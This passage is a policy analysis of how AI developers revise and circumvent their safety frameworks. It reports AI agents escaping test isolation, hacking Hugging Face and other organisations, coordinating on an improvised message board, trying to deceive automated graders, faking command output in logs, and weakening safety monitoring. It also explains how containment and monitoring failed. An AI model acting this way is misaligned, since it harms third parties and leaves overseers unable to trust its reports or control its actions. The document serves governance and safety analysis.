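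Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

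Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without a pause or near-pause, possibly lasting years. This created the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, and he wanted to remove that pressure before it grew.

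Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put more weight on competitors. He told TIME, in an interview that Futurism quotes, that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping its training, and that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports similar concerns from the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

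Karnofsky's argument is the stronger of the two because it holds even if no competitor exists. If a rule punishes a company for finding danger, the company will tend to find less of it. But without the punishment, a finding has no consequence. Anthropic could comply fully with the new policy by reporting that a model is dangerous and explaining why it is going ahead anyway.

Kaplan's argument depends on how a pause would affect everyone else. GovAI thinks a pause could have been a credible warning that pushed others to act. But Karnofsky expects that, while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, outsiders would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm and some companies close behind would see an opportunity. No leading developer has tested either prediction with a long pause.

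### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The critics mainly dispute the meaning of "commitment". One commenter on LessWrong argues that a company has not committed itself to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another says that people chose careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected drastic revisions to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In his own post, he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

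Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

The criticism reached a wider public in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its decision to drop the promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than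 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures are good evidence of lost trust, but they can't show whether the old promise was workable. Anthropic had written in its July policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where it had not promised to.

Anthropic's defence is awkward whether or not the company would have paused under its earlier policy. If it would have, the public lost an important protection in February. Otherwise, the public lost little, but the earlier policy had misled people about what Anthropic would do. Karnofsky comes close to accepting the second possibility when he writes that he does not believe such a policy will make any frontier company pause alone for long. GovAI's writers also thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why the change troubled them less than it did others.

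Dropping the pause looks more like an open amendment than circumvention. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length before any model had triggered the pause. This was also more honest than the alternative Anthropic says it considered, keeping the higher safety levels but defining them so that compliance was easy. That would have kept the promise in name only, and few outsiders would have noticed.

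### Changing a threshold when a model is close to it

A less well-known part of the same rewrite is harder to defend. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case had to identify the risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

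The threshold that replaced it was much higher. A model would now have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has since revised this definition twice. In April it specified that overall progress in AI capabilities had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the existing trend might just continue.

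The explanation is coherent, but both revisions probably make the threshold harder to reach. Crossing it obliges Anthropic to get an outside review of any Risk Report it publishes with significant redactions. The threshold also determines which models Anthropic's promises about competitors cover.

The practical loss may have been small. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its February announcement, and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground as an affirmative case. Anthropic has also tightened the policy in places. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. But the affirmative case, more than the pause, is an example of a rule that changed just as it was about to apply.

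In an earlier example, from May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees stealing model weights. That same month it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for the model that the launch-day forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls Claude 4 Opus. Anthropic said the relevant dangers did not depend much on insiders, because misuse was more likely to come from jailbreaks than from theft. Karnofsky later added that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but only Karnofsky's explains why Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it activated ASL-3.

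### When a rival has weaker safeguards

METR's original proposal already made an exception for cases where competitors were careless. According to the passage Karnofsky quotes, a developer might in some scenarios continue its work if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way to prevent them. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

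OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes such a clause. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

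Anthropic has turned its own clause around. It used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, and it now starts from a lower level that it will raise in certain circumstances. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic describes three:

- If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong safety argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
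- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their level of protection, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither of the first two cases covers a close race with at least one careless rival, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in what may be the most likely case.

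The argument for such clauses is that a careful company's safeguards achieve nothing if attackers can use someone else's model. Suppose a rival's unguarded model gives a group of attackers a 10% chance of success. If Anthropic's model would only give them the same help, removing its safeguards adds almost nothing to the risk. But if it gave them an independent 10% chance, the total would rise to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Loss of control is closer to the second case, because each developer's model can go wrong regardless of what the others do. The argument is therefore much weaker for loss of control than for misuse.

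These clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival stops it from simply dropping to that rival's level, but it could keep the promise by being only slightly better than a very poor competitor. A developer will also often know too little about a rival's private safeguards to judge whether they are comparable. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions apply.

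### OpenAI's revisions since August

OpenAI has mostly moved in the opposite direction since the Hugging Face attack. Several of its changes appeared in the posts on pacing, Astra and safety cases described earlier, and the latest are in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026.

| When | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI extends its automated monitoring to more training runs and tests | Tighter |
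| August and September | OpenAI sets stricter security controls for Astra, its first model at the Critical level | Tighter, but later than it had planned |
| September | OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues | Tighter, though still in progress at the time |
| November | OpenAI introduces safety cases, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release | Tighter |

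Unlike OpenAI's narrowing of the GPT-5.3-Codex rule in February, none of these changes plainly loosened a safeguard. But they came after a serious public failure, and OpenAI announced them in posts that it could replace with another post.

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic has moved toward this approach, replacing its lists of required controls for future models with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument". Arguments adapt to new models better than lists do. But it is also much harder to show that a company has breached its rules, because outsiders can check whether a required control is missing but can only give an opinion on whether an argument is strong. A company that moves from lists to arguments may never need to rewrite its rules, so it matters a great deal who judges the arguments.

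### Limits on rewriting

Gallagher complains that current law does nothing to stop companies from weakening commitments that become inconvenient. The least burdensome remedy would be to require companies to publish their reasons for every change. This would have made no difference when Anthropic dropped the pause, because it gave long reasons for doing so. It might have helped with a smaller change. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy and, according to GovAI, included no explanation, although a few paragraphs would have been enough.

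Advance notice would have done more. Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to publish changes before they took effect, but it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The new policy allows this, since it promises to publish changes "prior to or on" the date they take effect. Readers spotted two unclear passages, one of them the definition of the new research threshold, and Anthropic corrected both within six weeks. A 90-day notice period would have let readers raise these problems before the policy took effect. It would also have prolonged the pressure Karnofsky describes by three months, but that seems tolerable because he had already been pushing for the change for about a year. Changes that only tighten a rule should be exempt. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to wait until November to extend its monitoring.

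An outside reviewer could have asked Anthropic questions that the public could not, such as how close its unreleased models were to the thresholds it was removing. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic does not require an outside review of them. Outsiders review some of its Risk Reports and check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. A reviewer without a veto would probably not have persuaded Anthropic to keep the pause, because Anthropic had thought its reasons through and GovAI's researchers largely agreed with them. The reviewer might have persuaded it to keep the affirmative case, or at least to explain why it was removed. Outside review would cause some delay and require Anthropic to share confidential test results. Anthropic also says that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its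 Risk Reports, and reviewing a policy change would require much the same expertise.

A freeze on changes while a model is near a threshold would have had a larger effect. Anthropic could not have removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that its model had reached it, and it might have had to exclude sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 well before the standard first applied. But a company could escape a freeze by denying that its model was close, so the pressure Karnofsky wanted to remove would return at an earlier stage. Frontier models may also now always be close to some threshold, in which case the freeze would never end.

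A better version would apply the old rule to any model already in training or testing when the company proposes to loosen it. Nobody would then have to decide what counts as close. Anthropic would have had to run two sets of rules for some months and perhaps write one more affirmative case. Its promise to pause would also still have applied to models already in training, but Anthropic had not yet had to pause for any model, so the extra burden would probably have been modest.

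Of these limits, only an outright ban on lowering protection would certainly have kept the pause, but it would also have been the most burdensome. If Karnofsky is right about the timetable, Anthropic could have had to choose within two years between stopping while its rivals continued and interpreting its own rules generously. A ban would also discourage ambitious promises. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had expected people to treat its promises as permanent. A narrower ban, on removing safeguards already in operation without an equal replacement, would avoid most of these problems. It would have required little change from Anthropic, which kept its ASL-3 protections in February anyway, but it would not have protected the pause.

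If the law applied these limits only to the framework a company maintains for SB 53, none of them would have covered the February rewrite, because the pause was in Anthropic's separate voluntary policy. Extending the limits to voluntary policies might lead companies to stop publishing anything the law does not require. Requirements to give notice and publish reasons are light enough that most companies would probably accept them for both documents. They would be less likely to accept a ban on lowering protection, and could withdraw their voluntary policies before it took effect.

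## When may a developer run its models internally with safeguards off?

A developer can switch off its safeguards, at least inside the company, without changing its rules, and sometimes it has a good reason to. Refusals and classifiers that cut off dangerous answers can both hide a model's hacking ability, as refusals did in Heron's first test. A developer that tested only the protected version would not know what a thief could do with stolen weights, so it could not tell how strong its safeguards needed to be.

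This justifies removing only the protections that lower the score. Refusals and filters lower it, but a model can solve just as many challenges while someone watches its logs. Isolation is a harder case, because some tasks need outside software and a sealed test is less realistic. But a model without refusals is more dangerous than the one customers get, so testing it calls for stronger isolation and closer monitoring than usual. In *AIPolitics 25*, a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, Saunders calls it defensible to run such a test without classifiers, but adds, "What doesn't follow is that the monitoring comes off too."

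### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It never intended to release the research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on both models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers, and the research model did most of the damage.

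In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", because it was testing hacking ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models lacked the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

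The classifiers were the only safeguard that OpenAI clearly needed to turn off for the test. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its normal product setup, including the standing instructions, could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. If keeping that setup would have barely changed the scores, OpenAI gave up a lot of safety without measuring the models any better. In each run that OpenAI rechecked, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Blocking those actions might have distorted the results, but OpenAI could have set auto-review to send warnings without blocking anything.

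OpenAI intended to keep the models isolated and had described the test environment as "highly isolated". But the models could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they got out through previously unknown flaws in it. Saunders cites Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argues that this connection meant the environment was never sealed. OpenAI answers that some work needed the packages and that it based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. That is a fair defence of the original design, but a weaker defence of keeping that design after agents began getting around it in May.

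The monitoring had gaps too. A network security tool raised several alerts, but OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on staff's use of coding agents, and the system it uses now did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack, but it supports the critics' main complaint that OpenAI could have monitored the test without spoiling it.

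The choice of tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among these 198. OpenAI could have removed those tasks and lost little information about its current models, although it can be hard to distinguish an impossible task from one that only the next model will solve.

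### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff saw signs of trouble well before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. | OpenAI describes no response. |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test and found agents misusing the shared service. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
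| July 5 | After the service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| July 8 to 13 | OpenAI describes no alert while agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. | The tests continued. |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced the break-in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
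| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led staff to connect OpenAI's agents to the attack. | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face. |

OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. According to Saunders, the Financial Times reported that after models had escaped in earlier tests, someone warned OpenAI that its training methods might lead to an attack like this one. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the warning itself.

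OpenAI's conduct on June 27 is the hardest to defend. Its responders already knew that the agents under test were misusing a shared service to reach other parts of the network, yet the test continued. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. The restart on July 7 is easier to defend, because OpenAI had tried to fix the problem. But it resumed one of its riskiest kinds of test two days after discovering that its containment had failed, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. The restarted test lacked the monitoring that OpenAI now thinks would have caught them.

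Switching off the classifiers was a justified exception, because OpenAI could not have made its intended measurement with them on. The failed isolation began as an honest error. Whether it became circumvention depends on what the on-call staff understood on June 27, which is not clear from the public record. If they realised that the agents had defeated the isolation, letting the test run for another week was circumvention, because they gave no reason for continuing without that protection. If they thought the agents were still inside a sealed network, they made a serious mistake.

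### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, beginning in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations when it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

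The models kept their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Anthropic said it leaves these out to measure what the underlying model can do, which is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This evaluation was not properly contained, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside security company that provided the test environment, left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet connection. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out.

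Anthropic therefore sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This fits most of what happened, though the oldest of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. That view also puts more of the blame on the people running the test. Anthropic's agents used a connection that nobody had checked, while OpenAI's had to find an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped.

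On these facts, Anthropic was careless but did not circumvent its safeguards. It did not know that the connection was open, and it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found evidence that a model might have used an open connection. But its reason for removing the classifiers did not justify leaving the tests unmonitored, and the first intrusion went unnoticed for about three months.

### Safeguards off outside a test

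Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, think the problem goes beyond a few badly contained tests. At their September briefing, reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought running models with "cyber safeguards off" was "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents. He also suspected that the evaluations published before a release do not reflect how the companies have been using the model.

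Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI agrees that the agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reached its graders or monitors.

Chan did not point to a specific case, so his remarks are weak evidence of how common the practice is. But they do show that the need to measure a model's dangerous abilities doesn't justify every internal use without safeguards. An engineer who uses an unprotected model to write ordinary code is not measuring those abilities, and neither is a team that leaves the filters off after a test for convenience. Chan's other point is harder to answer. If a company tests the protected version for its system card while staff use an unprotected one, the card may describe the product accurately but give readers little information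 about the risk inside the company.

### Had the models reached OpenAI's Critical threshold?

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped developing the models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt to further development when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal".

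Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the research model "looks awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that it met them on a plain reading, but saw room for dispute over the phrase "of all severity levels", which might require a more serious flaw than the agents had used, such as one giving control over the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

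Johnson's doubt applies only to the first definition, because the second does not mention severity. The second also fits the facts better. The agents had test questions to answer, and they decided on their own to attack Hugging Face and worked out how to do it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

The critics have the stronger reading of the threshold, because the agents found and exploited new flaws, and the framework gives attacks that use such flaws as an example of a novel operation. OpenAI could argue that the threshold describes what one model can do, while this attack depended on many agents sharing their discoveries. That argument is not very persuasive, because an attacker could also run many copies of the same model. OpenAI's better argument is that the agents got in partly by using credentials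 that other people had left exposed online, which makes the target look less "hardened".

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a thorough review. On July 28, OpenAI said it would take the results to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee under the framework. It then gave its first Critical rating to a different model, Astra, which it says played no part in the attack. The research model apparently never received that rating. In explaining Astra's rating, OpenAI referred to finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, but left out the wording about severity that Johnson's doubt was based on.

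The missing rating had a limited effect on the research model itself, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it and its derivatives on July 25. But a rating would have required OpenAI to specify a standard for safeguards before resuming development, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself when to lift a voluntary stop. The standard was also unfinished, and AI Lab Watch had noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

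Johnson also revived the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said that model did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, but the agents in July had worked for days without human direction. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnson asked. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires these safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, and that few of its staff used the research model. But hundreds of agents were running at once, so that would be a very narrow reading of "large-scale".

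### The pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed each run once it met new security requirements. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and on August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development for safety reasons.

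OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own announcement, however, it listed the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra as two developments that had added urgency to the work. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the changes. The reason for the pause still matters for judging the framework. If the Critical threshold prompted it, the framework worked in part, whereas if the attack did, OpenAI was responding to harm that had already happened.

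OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause weeks later, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. The second escape suggests that the August fixes were not enough, but OpenAI responded much better than in June, when an alert about agents misusing the network did not even lead it to stop the test.

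OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off the model's output in a research job within 35 seconds. An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it doesn't depend on the person on call recognising a new kind of problem.

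### Who answers when an agent weakens the monitoring?

Monitoring and automatic stops work only while they are switched on. By mid-September, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to AP's *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026). In October it disclosed that its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring. If an employee had done this on OpenAI's orders, it would plainly be OpenAI's conduct. It is harder to say what the company must answer for when an agent does it unasked.

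Suppose Heron's developer tells an agent to speed up a slow computing system, and the agent switches off a monitor to do it. One approach is to treat the agent's actions as the developer's own. Employers are generally responsible for what their employees do in the course of their work, and the case for holding a developer responsible is arguably stronger, since it trained the agent, set the task and gave it access to the monitor. Nobody would have to prove what any manager knew, and the developer could not avoid responsibility by leaving awkward decisions to software.

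Treating every act of an agent as the company's own works well for deciding who must repair the damage, and often for deciding whether there was a breach. If a developer promised continuous monitoring in its framework under SB 53, it has arguably failed to comply no matter who or what turned the monitor off. OpenAI already writes in the framework for its legal duties that its risk assessments cover internal use "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight. But this approach would not distinguish a developer deceived by its model from one that deliberately disabled its monitoring. It might also discourage companies from disclosing such incidents.

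A second approach is to ask whether the company was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. The most important question is why the agent could change the monitor at all. A careful developer would ensure that the agent could not get that permission, and would have a separate system raise an alarm when monitoring stops. It also matters whether the company had been warned. In its August report, OpenAI told other organisations to assume that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself", so it would struggle to argue in October that an agent's interference with monitoring was unforeseeable.

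OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published the same month, asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. A court assessing negligence would still have to decide what security is reasonable in a field where the companies set most of the standards. Saunders observed in July that nobody had proposed a theory of who could be charged with a crime over the Hugging Face attack. Civil responsibility is easier to establish, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

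Neither approach is enough to establish circumvention, because the developer must also have known, or had good reason to know, what was happening and carried on. Once an engineer sees that the agent has switched off the monitor, continuing the work without it is a human decision. If the engineer restores the monitor within twenty minutes, the developer may have been negligent in letting the agent reach it, but it has not circumvented its own safeguard. It has done so if the engineer reads the alert on Friday and leaves the monitor off until Monday because training is going well.

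Deciding whose knowledge counts is the difficult part. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew things that its leaders apparently did not grasp even a week later. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping bad news from them. But it would be unfair to blame the company because one junior employee had half-understood a log. A sensible compromise is to count the knowledge of anyone with the authority or duty to stop the work, including on-call staff.

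A model's act therefore becomes circumvention by its developer when such a person knows, or has good reason to know, that a protection is down and lets the work continue without justification. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes shows roughly how quickly a developer can be expected to act. A developer that ignores alerts should be treated as knowing what they would have revealed. A developer is also responsible for an outcome it set up. If Heron's managers knew that monitoring was the system's largest removable cost and told the agent to cut costs by any means, they could hardly claim that they didn't expect it to remove monitoring.

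Agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring. Whether OpenAI itself circumvented it depends on how the agents got the access to do this, when someone responsible noticed, and what that person did next.

### Conditions for a justified exception

A ban on testing models without refusals would force developers to guess at the dangers they most need to measure. The disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the criticism that followed, suggest conditions for running such tests safely, though no single source lists them all.

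Someone other than the person waiting for the results should approve the test in writing before it starts. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before frontier training continues, and the same kind of documentation would suit a dangerous test. OpenAI also plans to settle who can pause work after an incident and who can approve a restart. A named approver would have been especially useful on July 7, when somebody had to judge whether two days of repairs were enough.

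The approval should have an end date and state what the test will measure and which safeguards would interfere with it, so that the others stay on. Anthropic's reason for removing its classifiers applies to measuring what a model can do, but would not apply to the same model writing routine code the following week. The European court set a similar limit in the diesel cases when it rejected an exception that would operate for most of the year.

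When a developer turns off one safeguard, it should put another in its place. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system running its models. OpenAI requires two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest work, because an agent may find a way through one of them. Both companies' failures suggest that developers should also check the isolation from inside the test environment before running the model. Anthropic could have discovered its open connection by trying to visit a website. Telling the model clearly which systems are off limits takes almost no effort, but a developer shouldn't rely on the model to obey.

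Live monitoring is the condition that both companies most clearly failed to meet. According to Saunders, Zack Korman, who runs a company that oversees AI agents, told TIME that developers should be confident a model cannot get out "but also have monitoring just in case you're wrong". The people watching must also be able to stop the test without first proving that something is wrong. OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Monitoring adds to computing costs, but a developer that cannot afford to watch a dangerous test can run a smaller one.

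Finally, the developer should record which safeguards were off, who approved this, what alerts it received and how staff responded. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it still had the transcripts. Records matter even more if the law exempts testing from disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress after the break-in, would require developers to report certain incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A developer might then never have to report an attack that began in a test, as the one on Hugging Face did, and its own record could be the only full account.

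## What evidence would establish that a developer circumvented its safeguards?

Egret's managers halved their testing two weeks before deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders could not learn the reason from the system card. Almost all the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the pilot, the old test plan and the messages about the launch date, is on the company's computers.

### What an investigator has to show

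Someone who suspects circumvention has to establish five facts, and each kind of evidence for them can mislead.

| Fact to establish | Evidence that can show it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied on the day | Dated copies of the framework, its changelog, written interpretations | The company may have edited the page since, or may keep a separate framework for legal purposes |
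| Which model people were using | System card, version numbers, release records, request logs | One product name can cover several versions, and the tested version may not be the one in use |
| Which safeguards ran | Monitoring logs, test logs, access settings, records of changes | A safeguard may have covered only part of the model's activity, and a model may have tampered with the log |
| What the developer knew | Alerts, internal messages, meeting notes, staff testimony | Messages lose their context, memories shift, and people who expect trouble write less down |
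| What reason it recorded | Approvals, decision records, safeguards reports | Someone may have written the reason after the event |

A framework on a company's website is poor evidence of what the company had promised a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face had quietly changed its public account of the break-in to clarify that the agents had not compromised the cloud company Modal itself. The change was a correction by the victim, but a reader who first saw the page a day later would not have known that an earlier version existed. METR (2026) took more care in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences, and promised a further update if Anthropic's changes to the report materially affected its opinions.

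A developer can truthfully say that it has a monitoring system even when the system does not cover the activity in question. An auditor who watched OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents in June would have seen a working safeguard, but it did not cover the hacking tests. The useful evidence is a record of what the monitor covered on a particular day and of any changes to its settings.

Even a complete log can contain false output. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July attack, describes agents that learned to display one command while running another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better fakes. OpenAI stated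 that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs reaching its graders or monitors. That may still be true, because a log can accurately record output that an agent has faked. An investigator should therefore compare transcripts with evidence the model could not reach, such as network records kept on a separate system.

Knowledge is usually the hardest of the five to prove. A timestamped alert, with a record of who opened it, is better evidence than a later recollection. Internal messages are valuable but easy to misread. An engineer who jokes about "gaming the eval" may be describing an ordinary bug fix, and a lack of incriminating messages may only mean that a manager who wanted deniability used the phone. Circumstantial evidence can partly make up for missing direct evidence, as the pilot does in Egret's case.

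When someone gives a reason matters about as much as the reason itself. If the managers had written "half the testing computers have failed" before seeing any results, that would be strong evidence of a justified exception. The same sentence in an email to a journalist six weeks later would be very weak evidence without a repair record to support it.

### When a score is close to the limit

The value of a system card's number as evidence depends on how the developer got it. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that lies on more than 50% of a test's questions, a rule much like xAI's, and the model lies on 490 of the test's 1,000 questions.

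The model scored 49%, but the 1,000 questions are only a sample of the situations in which it might lie. The standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 52%. The model passed, but its true rate could plausibly be above the limit.

Suppose the model's true rate of lying is 52%, so it should fail. On average it will lie on 520 of 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of about 16. It passes if it lies on 500 or fewer, which happens in about 10.3% of runs. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has about a 42% chance (1 − 0.897^5) of reporting a pass, and every figure it publishes can still be true.

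| What the developer reports | Chance of passing if the true rate is 52% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 48% |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 90% |
| The lowest of five runs | 42% | Almost 100% |
| The average of five runs | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Averaging also helps an honest developer. A model with a true rate of 48% fails a single run one time in ten, and averaging five runs almost removes that risk. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the developer reuses the same 1,000 questions, any luck in choosing them affects every run, so both cherry-picking and averaging have less effect.

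A stricter rule would pass the model only if the whole interval lay below 50%, which would require a score of about 47% or less. That would nearly always stop the 52% model but let the 48% model through only about a quarter of the time on one run. A developer could honestly improve its chances by using more questions.

The developer should disclose every run, including the ones it abandoned, and should fix the rule for choosing or combining runs before it sees any results. Repeating a test is often sensible, for example after a software fault, so the number of runs doesn't by itself prove circumvention. Five runs under a rule written beforehand are better evidence than one, but if a developer had no rule and published only one of its five runs, there is good reason to ask for the other four.

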